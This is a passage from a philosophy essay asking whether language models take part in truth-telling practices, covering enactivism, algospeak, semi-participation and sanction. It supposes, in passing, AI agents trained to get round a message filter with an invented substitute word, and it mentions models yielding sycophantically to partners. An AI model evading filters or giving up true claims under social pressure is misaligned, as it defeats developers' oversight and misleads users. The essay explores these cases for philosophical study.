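The game rewards behaviour that would be a fault in truth-telling. In a simpler version with two letters, Llama 3.1 changed to its partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time after a failed first round. That is sensible when the only aim is to agree, but a model that gave up "Canberra" as readily would be sycophantic. A better experiment for REC would include disagreements about both conventions and facts. The agents might have to agree on a word for a bug in a program and also report whether the program had the bug, with a majority of them reporting wrongly. Agents that gave way about the word but not about the bug would be treating a convention and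 a fact differently, as people do.

### Language as something people do

Birhane and McGann would not accept results like these as evidence of participation, however good they were. They argue that big claims about language models depend on the mistaken assumptions that a language is a complete and stable thing, which a model could capture, and that data can contain everything essential about it. They compare language to a river and a dataset to water taken from it, since no amount of that water is a river.

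They are right that people do many things in conversation that don't show up in text. A pause or a tone of voice can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and people often convey meaning by what they leave unsaid. They cite a study by Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting, in which over 90 per cent of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were the same 25 jokes. The study used an early version of ChatGPT, but it illustrates how a system can have read a vast number of jokes without being very good at joking.

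Hutto and Myin also regard language as an activity. But a supporter of REC can agree and still think a model participates, because people can take part in a language without mastering all of it. A four-year-old's English is very incomplete, but she regularly makes claims. The missing pauses and gestures matter less for written truth-telling, which people can carry on by letter for years without meeting.

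Birhane and McGann also say that a model's output is fabrication even when it is accurate, because the same process produces accurate and inaccurate text. This argument seems too strong, because it would also count accurate human memories as fabrication. If a witness correctly remembers the colour of a car but misremembers its number plate, the same memory produces both reports, yet we don't say that she made up the colour.

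Birhane and McGann exclude models mainly because models have nothing at stake. In a job interview, a shop or a waiting room, people stand to gain or lose something by what they say, and they feel pride, guilt or embarrassment about it. ChatGPT risks nothing when it produces text, and in their view, all the values in the exchange belong to its users and makers. They accept that engineers might build artificial speakers one day, but they don't think fluent text could ever show that the engineers had succeeded.

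### Algospeak

Birhane and McGann illustrate the importance of stakes with "algospeak". Social media platforms automatically filter posts that contain certain words, including words about death, sex and mental health. People who need to discuss these subjects have invented substitutes, such as "unalive" for "dead", "accountants" for "sex workers" and "leg booty" for "LGBT+".

Birhane and McGann argue that using a new word to get round a filter requires what models lack. The users care enough about speaking to find a way round the filter, and others understand the new word because they have had similar experiences and know what the filter is blocking. Birhane and McGann concede that a model could swap words if suitably prompted, but doubt that it would do so spontaneously to keep a conversation going. They add that if models felt such pressure, we would probably already see them steering conversations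 towards what they wanted to talk about.

Algospeak shows that urgency leads people to invent words, but not that a speaker needs urgency to say something true or false. "He unalived himself in 2019" is true if he killed himself in 2019, whether the writer is a grieving friend or a bored clerk summarising a file. Birhane and McGann could answer that even the clerk is a living person who needs to eat and keep her job. That is true, but those stakes come from her life in general, not from her claim about the man.

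Training might also put a model under a kind of pressure. Suppose developers reward pairs of agents for finishing jobs together, but a filter deletes any message that contains the word "error". Pairs that happened to use another word would finish more jobs, and training would strengthen the habit. The agents would have got round the filter with a substitute that both understood and that no person had suggested. Birhane and McGann would presumably say that the purpose was still the developers'. They may be right, and then the disagreement is about van den Herik's requirement that participants use the activity for purposes of their own. The agents' behaviour can't settle that disagreement.

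### Matching a standard and being bound by it

Suppose a model passed all the tests in this section, so that it could discuss whether a claim was correct, repair its mistakes, resist pressure and admit ignorance. Someone could still object that it had only learned to match a standard of truth, whereas people commit themselves to one.

In *Semi-Participants*, Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov make this kind of objection. They call language models semi-participants because models reproduce the wording of a practice without helping to form its norms. They accept that recent models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 can evaluate their own outputs, but only by objectives people have fixed. In their view, a full participant can also revise the objectives.

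Participants in a practice can plausibly change the meanings of words, as astronomers did in 2006 when they adopted a new definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. It is much less plausible that participants can change the standard of truth. Nobody who takes part in truth-telling can decide that a claim counts as true whenever her friends like it, and a person who could change the standard to suit herself wouldn't be bound by it. So a fixed standard of truth isn't evidence that a model is only a semi-participant.

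Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov also use Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi's condition that a system's symbols have meaning for it only if it develops those meanings without being given any from outside. Children would fail this condition too, since they get their words from adults. Supporters of REC have particular reason to reject the condition, because REC explains content by practices that people learn from others.

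REC also rules out saying that a person performs an inner act of commitment that a model does not. Hutto and Myin would therefore have to find the difference in how people and models behave, or in the setting or history of that behavior.

A person can still care whether a claim was right after the conversation has ended. A woman who tells a friend that a bridge is closed, and finds it open the next day, may ring him to say so. An ordinary chatbot doesn't get back in touch to correct itself, and what it told one user yesterday usually has no effect on what it does today, even if it has since come across the correct information. This is a gap in its participation in truth-telling practices, and the experiments above don't test for it because they all study models within a single task or game.

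But developers could close much of this gap with a harness that kept a record of the model's claims, checked them later and sent corrections to the people who had relied on them. If a system did all this reliably, it would differ from the woman only in its history. More tests of its behaviour couldn't show whether that difference matters, because that depends on whether content requires a childhood like hers or whether such a childhood is just how humans come to have it.

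### Answerability and sanction

When the woman rings her friend, she is also accountable for what she says. He can ask why she thought the bridge was closed, and if she is careless too often he will stop trusting her. Van den Herik makes accountability part of what a practice is, but the term has two senses. A participant may be accountable because others can assess what she does by public criteria. In a fuller sense, she is accountable because others can demand an explanation from her and penalize her for a bad one.

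Language models are accountable in the weaker sense that anyone can check their answers. Butlin and Viebahn argue that models can't make assertions because nobody can sanction them. This argument requires accountability in the fuller sense, which includes being open to sanctions.

A sanction involves more than a change in behaviour. When a mother tells her son off for lying, she holds a particular statement against him, and he can protest that it was true, which may lead her to take back the reproach. With language models, consequences and the chance to answer a challenge mostly come separately. A low score in training makes a model less likely to give that answer again, so developers could be said to sanction models all the time, but usually nobody gives the model a reason or lets it reply. In conversation, a user can challenge a claim and the model can defend it, but a bad defence has no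 consequences for the model.

The separation isn't complete. Miroshnychenko and Beknazarov mention Anthropic's method of having a model evaluate its own outputs against written principles, which brings something like reasons into training. A developer could go further and let a model contest a score before it took effect. The model would then be able to answer for its claims in a way that had consequences for it, though this wouldn't settle whether those consequences would be bad for it.

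Some human cases suggest that a speaker can make a claim without being open to sanction for it. A dying man who tells his daughter where he hid the money is making a claim, though nobody will be able to punish him if it is false. An anonymous caller who reports a fire is also making a claim, and expects never to hear about it again. A defender of the sanction requirement can reply that both speakers learned to make claims among people who could hold them to account, and that both are the sort of being that can suffer for a lie. The first part of this reply appeals again to the speakers' history. The second part requires an account of what makes something good or bad for a speaker. The original enactivists base such an account on the idea that a living thing must keep itself going. Hutto and Myin gave up that idea, so if answerability requires a speaker with something to lose, REC will have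 to readopt the idea or find a replacement.
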